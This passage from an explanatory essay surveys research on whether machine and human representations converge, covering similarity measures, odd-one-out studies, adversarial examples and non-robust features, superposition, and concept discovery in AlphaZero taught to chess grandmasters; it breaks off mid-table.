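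The correction is to shuffle the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold *τ* that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. A score *s* with a maximum of 1 then becomes (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

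Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in the overall arrangement or the exact distances, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

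*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the researchers used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. In the five-item example, the vision model's tree links lemon to canary, canary to banana, banana to sparrow and sparrow to owl. The language model's tree links lemon to banana, banana to canary, canary to sparrow and sparrow to owl. Two of the four links are the same, so the overlap is 0.5.

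All 204 pairs of models shared more of these links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with the size of the models. The study by You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between models. At the loosest setting, a link twice as long in one model as in the other counts for half, and at the next setting for about a thousandth. The average score fell to 83% of its original value at the loosest setting and 35% at the next. Some fall was inevitable, but the tendency of overlap to grow with model size also faded as the rule became stricter. On this account, models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

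The spanning tree is less global than it seems. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared. In nearly every pair, the trees also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but the study did not establish a trend with model size.

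Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can itself remove or reverse a trend. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the most accidental similarity, which may not be the ones that match best. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.36 with a threshold of 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the larger model now seems less aligned despite its higher raw score. A similar reversal occurred in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared layers they had chosen in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested.

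That is not enough to restore the original claim, because LLaMA-1 contributed only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend. Another routine choice, how to rescale the representations before comparing them, could also reverse the results. It is still unknown whether models are converging globally. The models' arrangements also differ in more than how far they are stretched. When Shi and colleagues allowed any stretching that kept the distances in the same order, it explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line adjustment had.

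### Broad categories and fine detail

All these papers rely heavily on the same set of about a thousand pictures. In a set that small, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. Two models can both place a lorry nearest to a sports car because the set has no other cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding more pictures and captions. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In the larger set, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car at the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

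Chance overlap also falls as the set grows, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the comparison becoming much finer when the ten neighbours come from millions of items rather than a thousand. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so a finer comparison doesn't have to produce low scores. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. This also changes the meaning of the Aristotelian result, because the "local" neighbourhoods where agreement survived the correction for chance were fairly broad.

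Captions leave out detail, which may partly explain why vision and language models disagree. When researchers used Gemini, Google's AI model, to generate longer captions for a set of labelled photographs, agreement rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Vision and language models reached only 51–58% of that level on a measure that compares the order of all the distances, and 83–92% on CKA, which is dominated by the broadest differences.

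Better language models may not close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly followed it on tests closer to predicting text. The vision models were kept fixed, so improving both kinds together might still increase agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus on what the models would be converging to.

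Even perfect agreement would not show what the models had learned. Two networks could place the same images closest to every picture of a cow because both respond to grass. Landau and Keren (2026) raise this difficulty against the Platonic hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. It resembles Räz's difficulty about the airplane and the shiny tube. They recommend studying what each representation does inside the model, which is the purpose of the interventions described earlier. Models with overlapping training data can also agree because they picked up the same habits from the same web pages.

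### Choosing the odd one out

A common task for comparing models with people is to pick the picture that differs most from the other two in a set of three. People choose directly. For a model, researchers calculate the similarity of each pair and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. Given a lemon, a canary and a sparrow, the vision model in the example above would choose the sparrow and the language model would choose the lemon. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) defines a model's odd-one-out accuracy as the share of triplets on which it makes the same choice as people. Guessing would give 33%.

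*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used this task to find where models' judgments differ from people's. The researchers collected judgments from 473 people on three types of triplet. Coarse triplets showed pictures from three broadly different categories, fine triplets required subtle distinctions within one category, and boundary triplets tested whether people and models noticed that one picture belonged to a different category from the other two. Because people often disagree about such questions, the researchers also measured how often one person's answer matched the majority answer of the others.

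| Type of triplet | Agreement of one person with the majority | Agreement of models with the majority | Agreement after further training on human-like judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

A model can score higher than people because it only has to predict the majority answer, which individuals often don't give. The best model on the boundary triplets was an image classifier, but another classifier of the same general design was barely better than guessing on the coarse triplets. This makes sense because training rewards classifiers for separating lizards from lemons, but not specifically for placing lizards closer to fish than to fruit. One of the classifiers placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or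 backgrounds.

The models also differed from people in which cases they were unsure about. People take longer over triplets they find difficult, but on the coarse triplets the models' uncertainty was almost unrelated to people's response times. Two language models that also accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

To bring the models closer to people, the researchers adjusted one large vision model to imitate human choices, used it to label a much larger set of triplets, and trained other models on those labels. Afterwards the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals. They also became better at some tasks unrelated to odd-one-out choices. Their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests that gave them only one labelled example of each class, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs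 that models tend to misclassify.

These improvements suggest that some of the models' differences from people were failures to learn something useful. But people also wrote the labels for those tests, so the tests favour human categories. A model that found a useful distinction people have no name for would not score higher for it.

### The same choice for different reasons

A person and a model can pick the same odd one out while relying on different properties. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind the choices. They used 4.7 million human judgments about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, and 20 million choices from VGG-16, an older image classifier that psychologists and neuroscientists often study. To predict the choices, they fitted 68 dimensions for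 people and 70 for the network, with every object scoring zero or more on each dimension.

Two experts then judged what each dimension was about. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something was food. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed appearance with meaning, such as being both green and organic. Four other networks showed the same pattern. For example, a person might group lettuce with both green and red cabbage because all are vegetables, while a network that groups lettuce and cabbage mainly because they are green and leafy would leave out the red cabbage.

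Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, and changing the relevant part of a picture usually changed its score as expected. But when Mahner and colleagues compared these dimensions directly with the human ones, the match was only approximate. A dimension that seems to mean "food" may leave out some foods and include things that merely look like food.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, compared language models with people who had judged, in classic psychology experiments, how typical different things were of their categories. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. The models' groups matched the broad human categories well above chance, but the models captured typicality much less well. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between compression and detail. Storing only "bird" for both animals takes less information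 than storing how they differ, and by this measure the models' groupings were more compact than people's. People may have good reasons to keep the extra detail, since they use categories for many purposes besides compact storage.

### Shared mistakes

Researchers can also compare people and machines by checking whether they fail on the same items. If their mistakes are unrelated, two observers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. Error consistency divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible, which here is 18 percentage points. If they match on 91% of items, the value is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

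When Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann applied this measure in 2020, they found that different convolutional networks made very similar mistakes, but the consistency between networks and people was only a little above chance. In 2021, Geirhos and other colleagues reported that models trained on much larger datasets had narrowed the gap with people, though it was still substantial.

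### Inputs a network cannot tell apart

The tests so far use pictures that people chose. Another approach is to search for differences that a network ignores. Two things are metamers for an observer if they differ physically but the observer can't tell them apart. The two feathers that differ only in ultraviolet are metamers for a person but not for a bird.

Researchers can make a metamer for a network by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until one of the network's layers responds almost exactly as it does to a chosen photograph, such as one of a dog. Later layers then respond almost identically too, so the network labels both images "dog". In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues did this for many networks that process images or sounds. People usually couldn't recognise the metamers matched at a late layer, which often looked or sounded like noise, and other networks often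 couldn't either. So the differences each network ignored were partly specific to that network, which wasn't apparent from the similarity scores for ordinary pictures. People could more often recognise metamers from networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

*MAME*, which used people's responses to guide the search for metamers, found instead that people and models agreed fairly well about higher-level features of images but differed in low-level processing. According to the paper, the higher-level agreement fits other recent work on networks trained for robustness. One reason it gives for the low-level difference is that the first layer of ResNet-50 processes patches only 7 pixels wide and lacks filters for coarse patterns. Together, the two studies suggest that agreement depends on both the layer and the training.

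### What a single score can hide

Many comparisons adjust a model's representations before scoring them. The 2022 study of odd-one-out accuracy found that a linear transformation trained on human judgments substantially increased agreement, even on pictures it had not been trained on. Such a transformation can strengthen some differences in a representation and weaken others. Suppose a network represents every object by its colour and its kind, but gives colour ten times the weight. A fitted transformation can reverse the weights, so that the network seems to group objects as people do. Like a successful probe, this shows that the necessary information was present, but the network itself still gives more weight to colour.

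Such a fit can also change which model seems most human. Suppose it raises one model's agreement with people from 58% of triplets to 60%, and another's from 45% to 63% because the second model has a much larger representation for the fit to draw on. The second model now ranks higher, although the first grouped things more like people do before fitting. Gröger and colleagues mention a similar concern in neuroscience, where flexible fits to brain recordings can raise a model's score without showing that it works like a brain.

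Measured agreement also depends on which layer of a network is compared with people. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that all the convolutional networks it tested matched people best in their final layer. Networks of another design, trained on pictures with text, matched best in their middle layers. Always using the final layer would underestimate the second group's agreement with people, but picking the best layer for each model would give models with more layers more chances to score well.

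An average agreement score doesn't show where the disagreements are. Suppose two models each agree with a person on 95 of 100 pictures from the clothing catalogue. One differs on five blurred pictures of various garments, and the other on all five knitted shoes. The second model draws the boundary between shoes and sweaters in a different place than people do. It will disagree with them about almost every knitted shoe, and if a shop began to sell more of these, the model's agreement with people would fall sharply. To detect this, researchers have to look at which cases the disagreements involve, or collect cases near the boundary.

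### Where agreement is strong and where it breaks down

Agreement is strongest on the boundaries between familiar categories in ordinary pictures. Many classifiers learn these boundaries from human labels, so their success is weak evidence that the boundaries exist independently of people. The overlap between separately trained vision and language models is better evidence, because nobody trained the models to match each other. But this overlap could also partly reflect people's choices about what to photograph and describe.

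Agreement is weaker on how broad categories relate to one another and on how the members of a category differ. It can disappear entirely on images that nobody would encounter naturally, such as the metamers. Training can change all of these results, so they apply more to the particular models tested than to machines in general.

Most of these studies used everyday objects that already have names, where people and machines have the most in common. The results don't show how much agreement to expect on gene sequences or the spectra of distant stars. Most people have no intuitive sense of which of three spectra is the odd one out, so an odd-one-out test would provide little human judgment to compare with a model's.

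## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A model can label nearly every ordinary picture as people would while relying on patterns that no person notices. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that change a model's label but not a person's. The change to a photograph is usually too slight for people to notice, yet a network that labelled the original "cat" may confidently label the altered copy "dog".

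To find the alteration, researchers calculate how a small change to each number in the picture would affect the network's loss. They then shift every number slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label and repeat this many times, keeping the total change below a fixed limit. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. If a network detects a faint pattern by adding up 150,000 numbers, changing each by one brightness level out of 255 can change the sum by 150,000 levels.

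Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks misled by adversarial examples were often responding to real patterns, which help predict the labels of ordinary photographs but mean nothing to people. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as flaws, perhaps caused by a network fitting accidents of its training data.

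### Useful features and robust features

The paper defines its terms for a task with two classes. Let the label *y* be +1 for a sweater and −1 for a shoe. A feature *f* assigns a number to each picture *x*, on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance is 1. The feature is *ρ*-useful, for some *ρ* above zero, if

E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ *ρ*,

where E means the average over all pictures and their labels. In words, the feature tends to be positive for sweaters and negative for shoes. It is also *γ*-robustly useful, for some *γ* above zero, if

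E[ min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] ≥ *γ*.

Here *δ* is a small change to the picture, and the minimum means that an adversary picks the most harmful allowed change for each picture. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but its average falls below zero in the second.

Suppose that two features, one based on outline and one on a faint pattern, are always +1 or −1 and have the same sign as the label in 90% of pictures. Both then have a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If a tiny change to a picture can shift the outline feature by at most 0.1 and the faint one by 2, the results are:

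| Feature | Usefulness on ordinary pictures | Usefulness after the worst tiny change |
|---|---|---|
| outline | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| faint pattern | 0.8 | −1.2 |

Ordinary training favors neither feature over the other. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to maximize its error, discourages use of the faint one.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition of non-robust features vacuous. For any robust feature, someone can invent a non-robust one that matches it on every ordinary picture and differs only on slightly altered ones, much as Goodman invented grue to match green until 2050. The definition alone therefore can't show that networks use non-robust features, and that claim depends on two experiments.

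### Stripping non-robust features from the data

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these numbers, and capped it at 0.25 or 0.5. An alteration of size 0.5, spread evenly over a picture, changes each number by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255.

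In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training pictures. They began with an adversarially trained network, which had to rely mainly on robust features. To rebuild a picture of a frog, they took an unrelated training picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded almost as it did to the frog. They labeled the result "frog". Features the network did not use came from the unrelated picture, so they did not help predict the label.

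The researchers trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they also rebuilt the dataset using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. They tested all the networks on the original test set.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack, size 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
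| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the changed data produced a partly robust network, so the training method alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. The control pictures mostly resembled the unrelated ones they started from, yet a network trained on them classified ordinary photographs with 87.68% accuracy.

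### Labels that all look wrong

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to train a classifier by themselves. It had four steps:

1. Choose a wrong label for each training picture. In one version, the new label was always the next class on the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". In another version, the researchers picked the label at random.
2. Alter the picture slightly, until an ordinary network gives it the new label.
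3. Store the altered picture with its new label.
4. Train a fresh network on the result and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

To a person, every photograph in the first version has the wrong label. In the random version, only about one label in ten is right, by chance. The researchers ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet animals |
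|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. The network gave the correct label for 43.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%, even though the visible contents of its training pictures predicted the shifted labels perfectly. A person who learned from those pictures would call every deer a dog and get nothing right, and guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The network must have learned something from the alterations that also held in ordinary photographs. It did about as well, at 44%, on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of photographs that other researchers collected later.

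The random version is weaker evidence, because an alteration towards "deer" may slightly strengthen visible signs of a deer. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this by training a simple linear model that could use only robust features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random labels but 6.81% when trained on the shifted ones, which is worse than guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues also used their theory to explain why an alteration that fools one network often fools others. If separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, an alteration that reverses those features should affect them all. They trained five architectures on the shifted-label pictures. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network also fooled ordinary networks with that architecture.

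### Whether one network simply copied another

The wrong labels came from a trained network, so they carried information about what that network had learned. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that this information can be enough to teach a new network, even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A second network, trained only on those pictures and their wrong labels, labeled 49.7% of the test pictures correctly.

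In another demonstration, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on those labelled pictures then classified about 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment was a case of distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce another's outputs.

Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Their result held when the two networks had different architectures, so the second could not have copied the first one's weights. It could have copied the first one's features, but their theory predicts that. If those features had been useless for ordinary pictures, the second network would have failed on ordinary pictures. Useful features can still be crude. For example, a half-trained network might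 label green pictures "frog", and a network trained to imitate it would learn a real link between green backgrounds and frogs.

The reply successfully defends the claim that the copied features are useful, since the test used ordinary photographs with correct labels. But a network trained on Wallace's pictures of clothes learned to read digits, even though the pictures contained none. Similarly, an alteration that makes a network label an image "deer" may not contain any pattern found in photographs of deer. It might just activate the network's deer features indirectly.

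Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. In one test, these alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Alterations found in the usual way fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with the new alterations, the network trained on the altered pictures learned the visible, wrong rule and scored 2.5% on ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples of this kind "adversarial bugs".

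Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, although the title of the original paper suggests it. A strange output can therefore come from a predictive pattern or from a quirk of one network. Trying the same input on separately trained networks helps tell these apart, but networks trained the same way may share a quirk.

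### Whether other kinds of training find the same features

Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, added three methods that don't need labels. These train a network to represent two altered versions of a picture similarly, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise. They used each method to train networks on rebuilt pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then tested how well a simple probe could identify a picture's class from each network's representation.

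Their measure, relative usefulness, is this accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original pictures. If a method scores 80% with the originals and 40% with the rebuilt ones, the value is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same, though they transferred well between different architectures trained with labels.

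Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, which predict the label in one setting but fail in others. Here the settings are training methods. By Franklin-Hall's standard, robust features look much more like natural kinds, because learners with different aims can all use them.

It is less clear that non-robust features are unreal. A network trained to fill in missing patches can rely mostly on large, visible structures, so it may not encode a faint pattern even if the pattern predicts the label. The robot that balances a van's load ignores postcodes in the same way. The study does show that the usefulness of these features depends heavily on the training objective, as we would expect from the general argument about machine concepts.

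The study also weakens the evidence from the first experiment. The researchers rebuilt the robust dataset and tested it with a stronger attack. A network trained on it with labels kept 18.93% accuracy under attacks of size 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. Networks trained on it by the other methods had almost no robustness, so the data cannot be the only source of the vulnerability.

Useful non-robust features also occur outside photographs of everyday things. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them throughout medical image collections, where they look like noise to people. A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network about particular pictures, even if no adversary has altered them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference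 to non-robust features.

### More features than dimensions

A different explanation starts with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks. A network with two units can store only two features at right angles to each other. To store five, it can point them at the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions then overlap by about 0.31, so when one feature is fully present, the network also registers about 0.31 of each neighbour. Networks can tolerate this interference if features are rare, because they seldom occur together and small readings are easy to filter out.

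An adversary can add many small interferences together. Suppose 400 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Raising each feature by 0.005 increases the reading for "cat" by 400 × 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.2, without adding anything that looks like a cat. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues built, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, making the features rarer increased superposition and, with one exception, vulnerability, while adversarial training reduced both. The evidence from a full-sized image classifier is less direct. A tool for separating overlapping features worked better on adversarially trained versions, which suggests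 that they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in a full-sized network, so they could not test whether doing so would change its vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to testing the mechanism. They used an artificial task where the true answer was always known. In a network with enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, but adversarial examples appeared when there were too few dimensions. These transferred between networks only 5% of the time when the training data did not determine how networks arranged their features, but 98% when correlations in the data led networks to nearly the same arrangement.

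An attack that made an image classifier label a truck as a "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with how those classes overlapped inside the network. The correlation between overlaps and attacks was 0.89 when Stevinson and colleagues limited the network to two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 when they allowed ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

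Ilyas and colleagues took an alteration to contain faint patterns that themselves predict the label. On the superposition account, it might instead combine a trace of ordinary deer features with many unrelated features that happen to overlap with them. Gorton and Lewis propose that a new network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from such a mixture because the features involved are useful, but they did not test this. Goh's result counts against visible features having leaked into the shifted-label pictures, though it covers only simple linear features.

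The two accounts may also fit together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training removes a network's non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack and so less superposition. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and counted the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 in every setting tested, including two in which ordinary training kept all 100.

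The result is clear-cut partly because of how Elimadi set up the task. The strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, and the permitted attack was at least about five times a weak feature's typical value, so a network could hardly have kept the weak features and stayed robust. The networks also had to reproduce their input rather than predict a label, so the weak features were not predictive in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The study shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not that the same thing happens in image classifiers.

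### When people respond to the same alterations

An alteration may slightly affect people even if they don't notice it. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. Alterations designed to fool several networks at once also made people choose the wrong label more often.

Image changes designed to mislead networks can also influence people who are under no time pressure. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of one photograph, of a vase of flowers for example, for as long as they liked. They had altered one copy so that networks would label it "cat", for instance, and the other towards a different class. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people chose the first slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2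 levels out of 255. The researchers attributed the effect to statistical patterns in natural images that influence both people and networks.

Other experiments asked people to guess a machine's answer. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people adversarial images, many of them abstract patterns or what looked like static, with a choice of labels. People picked the machine's label more often than chance. But Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers re-examined this work in 2020 and found that the agreement was weaker than it had seemed, and varied greatly with the image and the other labels offered. People can also guess that a machine would call a yellow and black pattern a school bus without being inclined to see a school bus in it themselves.

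These effects show that human and machine perception are not completely separate, but the effects are small. An alteration that almost always changes a network's classification shifts people's choices only slightly, and researchers can detect the shift only by averaging over many trials. Some alterations may affect people through faint versions of ordinary visual cues, while the parts that matter most to networks have no effect on people.

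### New cues for old categories

The shifted-label experiment is good evidence that networks trained with labels rely on predictive patterns that people don't consciously use. It is more doubtful that these patterns count as machine-only concepts. They carry over to new photographs and other architectures, as a reusable concept should, but mostly not to other training methods. That makes them more like Boge's functional proxies, which function as concepts within some tasks but fail outside them.

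The patterns are also new only in a limited sense. The networks learned unfamiliar ways to apply labels that people had chosen, just as the catalogue model used knitting to recognise sweaters, but they did not discover new categories.

The experiments also do not show where the patterns come from. A faint pattern that predicts "deer" might come from the fine texture of a deer's coat, or from the cameras and image compression that people happened to use for photographs of deer. Either would help a network classify new photographs taken in the same way, but only the first would reveal anything about deer.

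## Machine concepts that people have learned or named

People may be able to learn a concept that only machines use today. Been Kim, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, pictures everything that people represent and everything that a machine represents as two overlapping circles. The machine-only concepts are in the part of the machine's circle outside the overlap. Kim and several collaborators argue that research on the inside of networks has mostly looked at the overlap, and that people could learn more from the rest of the machine's circle.

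The usual example of a machine concept comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. But a concept has to be reusable, so a single move doesn't qualify, and nobody has yet worked out a general idea behind this one.

The circles also make the division look sharper than it is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would differ on close inspection. For example, Mahner and colleagues found familiar-looking dimensions in an image classifier that matched human ones only approximately.

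### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

Chess is a good place to look for machine-only concepts, because centuries of recorded games show roughly what people know, and programs have long played better than any person. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses the network to explore continuations.

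In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human concepts in the network. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose designers had written ideas such as king safety into formulas. The probes could read many of the concepts much better from the trained network than from the raw board or an untrained network. Most became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also worked out how much each type of piece contributed to the network's estimate of the result, and these values approached those beginners learn.

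This is better evidence of convergence than most of the image studies provide, because people supplied no labels or examples. But AlphaZero had the same rules and goal as human players, and Franklin-Hall's account of natural kinds predicts agreement between inquirers with similar aims. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether systems with different goals would converge with humans.

The agreement was also incomplete. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network early in training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues extracted patterns from the network's later layers without specifying concepts in advance, but left most of them unexplained.

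Separate training runs produced different results. In one famous opening, human experts consider two replies by Black about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly favored the alternative. Some of the concepts a machine learns may therefore be specific to a single training run.

### Searching for concepts outside human play

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) therefore searched AlphaZero's network without a list of human concepts. They started with positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something it had learned near the end of its training.

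For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others it had considered and rejected. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's representation, meaning a list of weights *v*, one for each number in the representation. To score a position with representation *z*, they multiplied each number by its weight and added the results, which gives *v* · *z*. They looked for weights that made the chosen continuation score higher than the rejected ones at every step. Among these, they took the *v* with the smallest total of absolute weights, which makes the direction sparse, with most weights at zero.

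Suppose that a layer had only three units, with these representations:

| Step | Chosen continuation | Rejected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 4) |
| 2 | (6, 1, 3) | (2, 3, 1) |

The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen continuation scores of 5 and 6, and the rejected one scores of 3 and 2. Neither of the other two units could separate the continuations on its own. Researchers can also use the method to find the reverse pattern, where the chosen continuation scores lower, since a good plan may work by preventing something.

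The real layers had up to 16,384 units, so a few comparisons could easily produce a direction that was meaningless in other positions. The researchers filtered the candidates in two ways. First, they tested whether a student network could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected other positions where it also separated the chosen continuation from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

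The second filter used a novelty score. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of representations varied. They then rebuilt each concept's direction as closely as they could from the first *k* directions of each set. The novelty score was the squared error left by the human set minus the error left by AlphaZero's, so errors of 0.5 and 0.3 would give a score of 0.2. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

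The novelty score depends on how AlphaZero's network encodes the positions that grandmasters reached. It doesn't directly measure what grandmasters know, so an idea that people understand but seldom get to play could count as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one.

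| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
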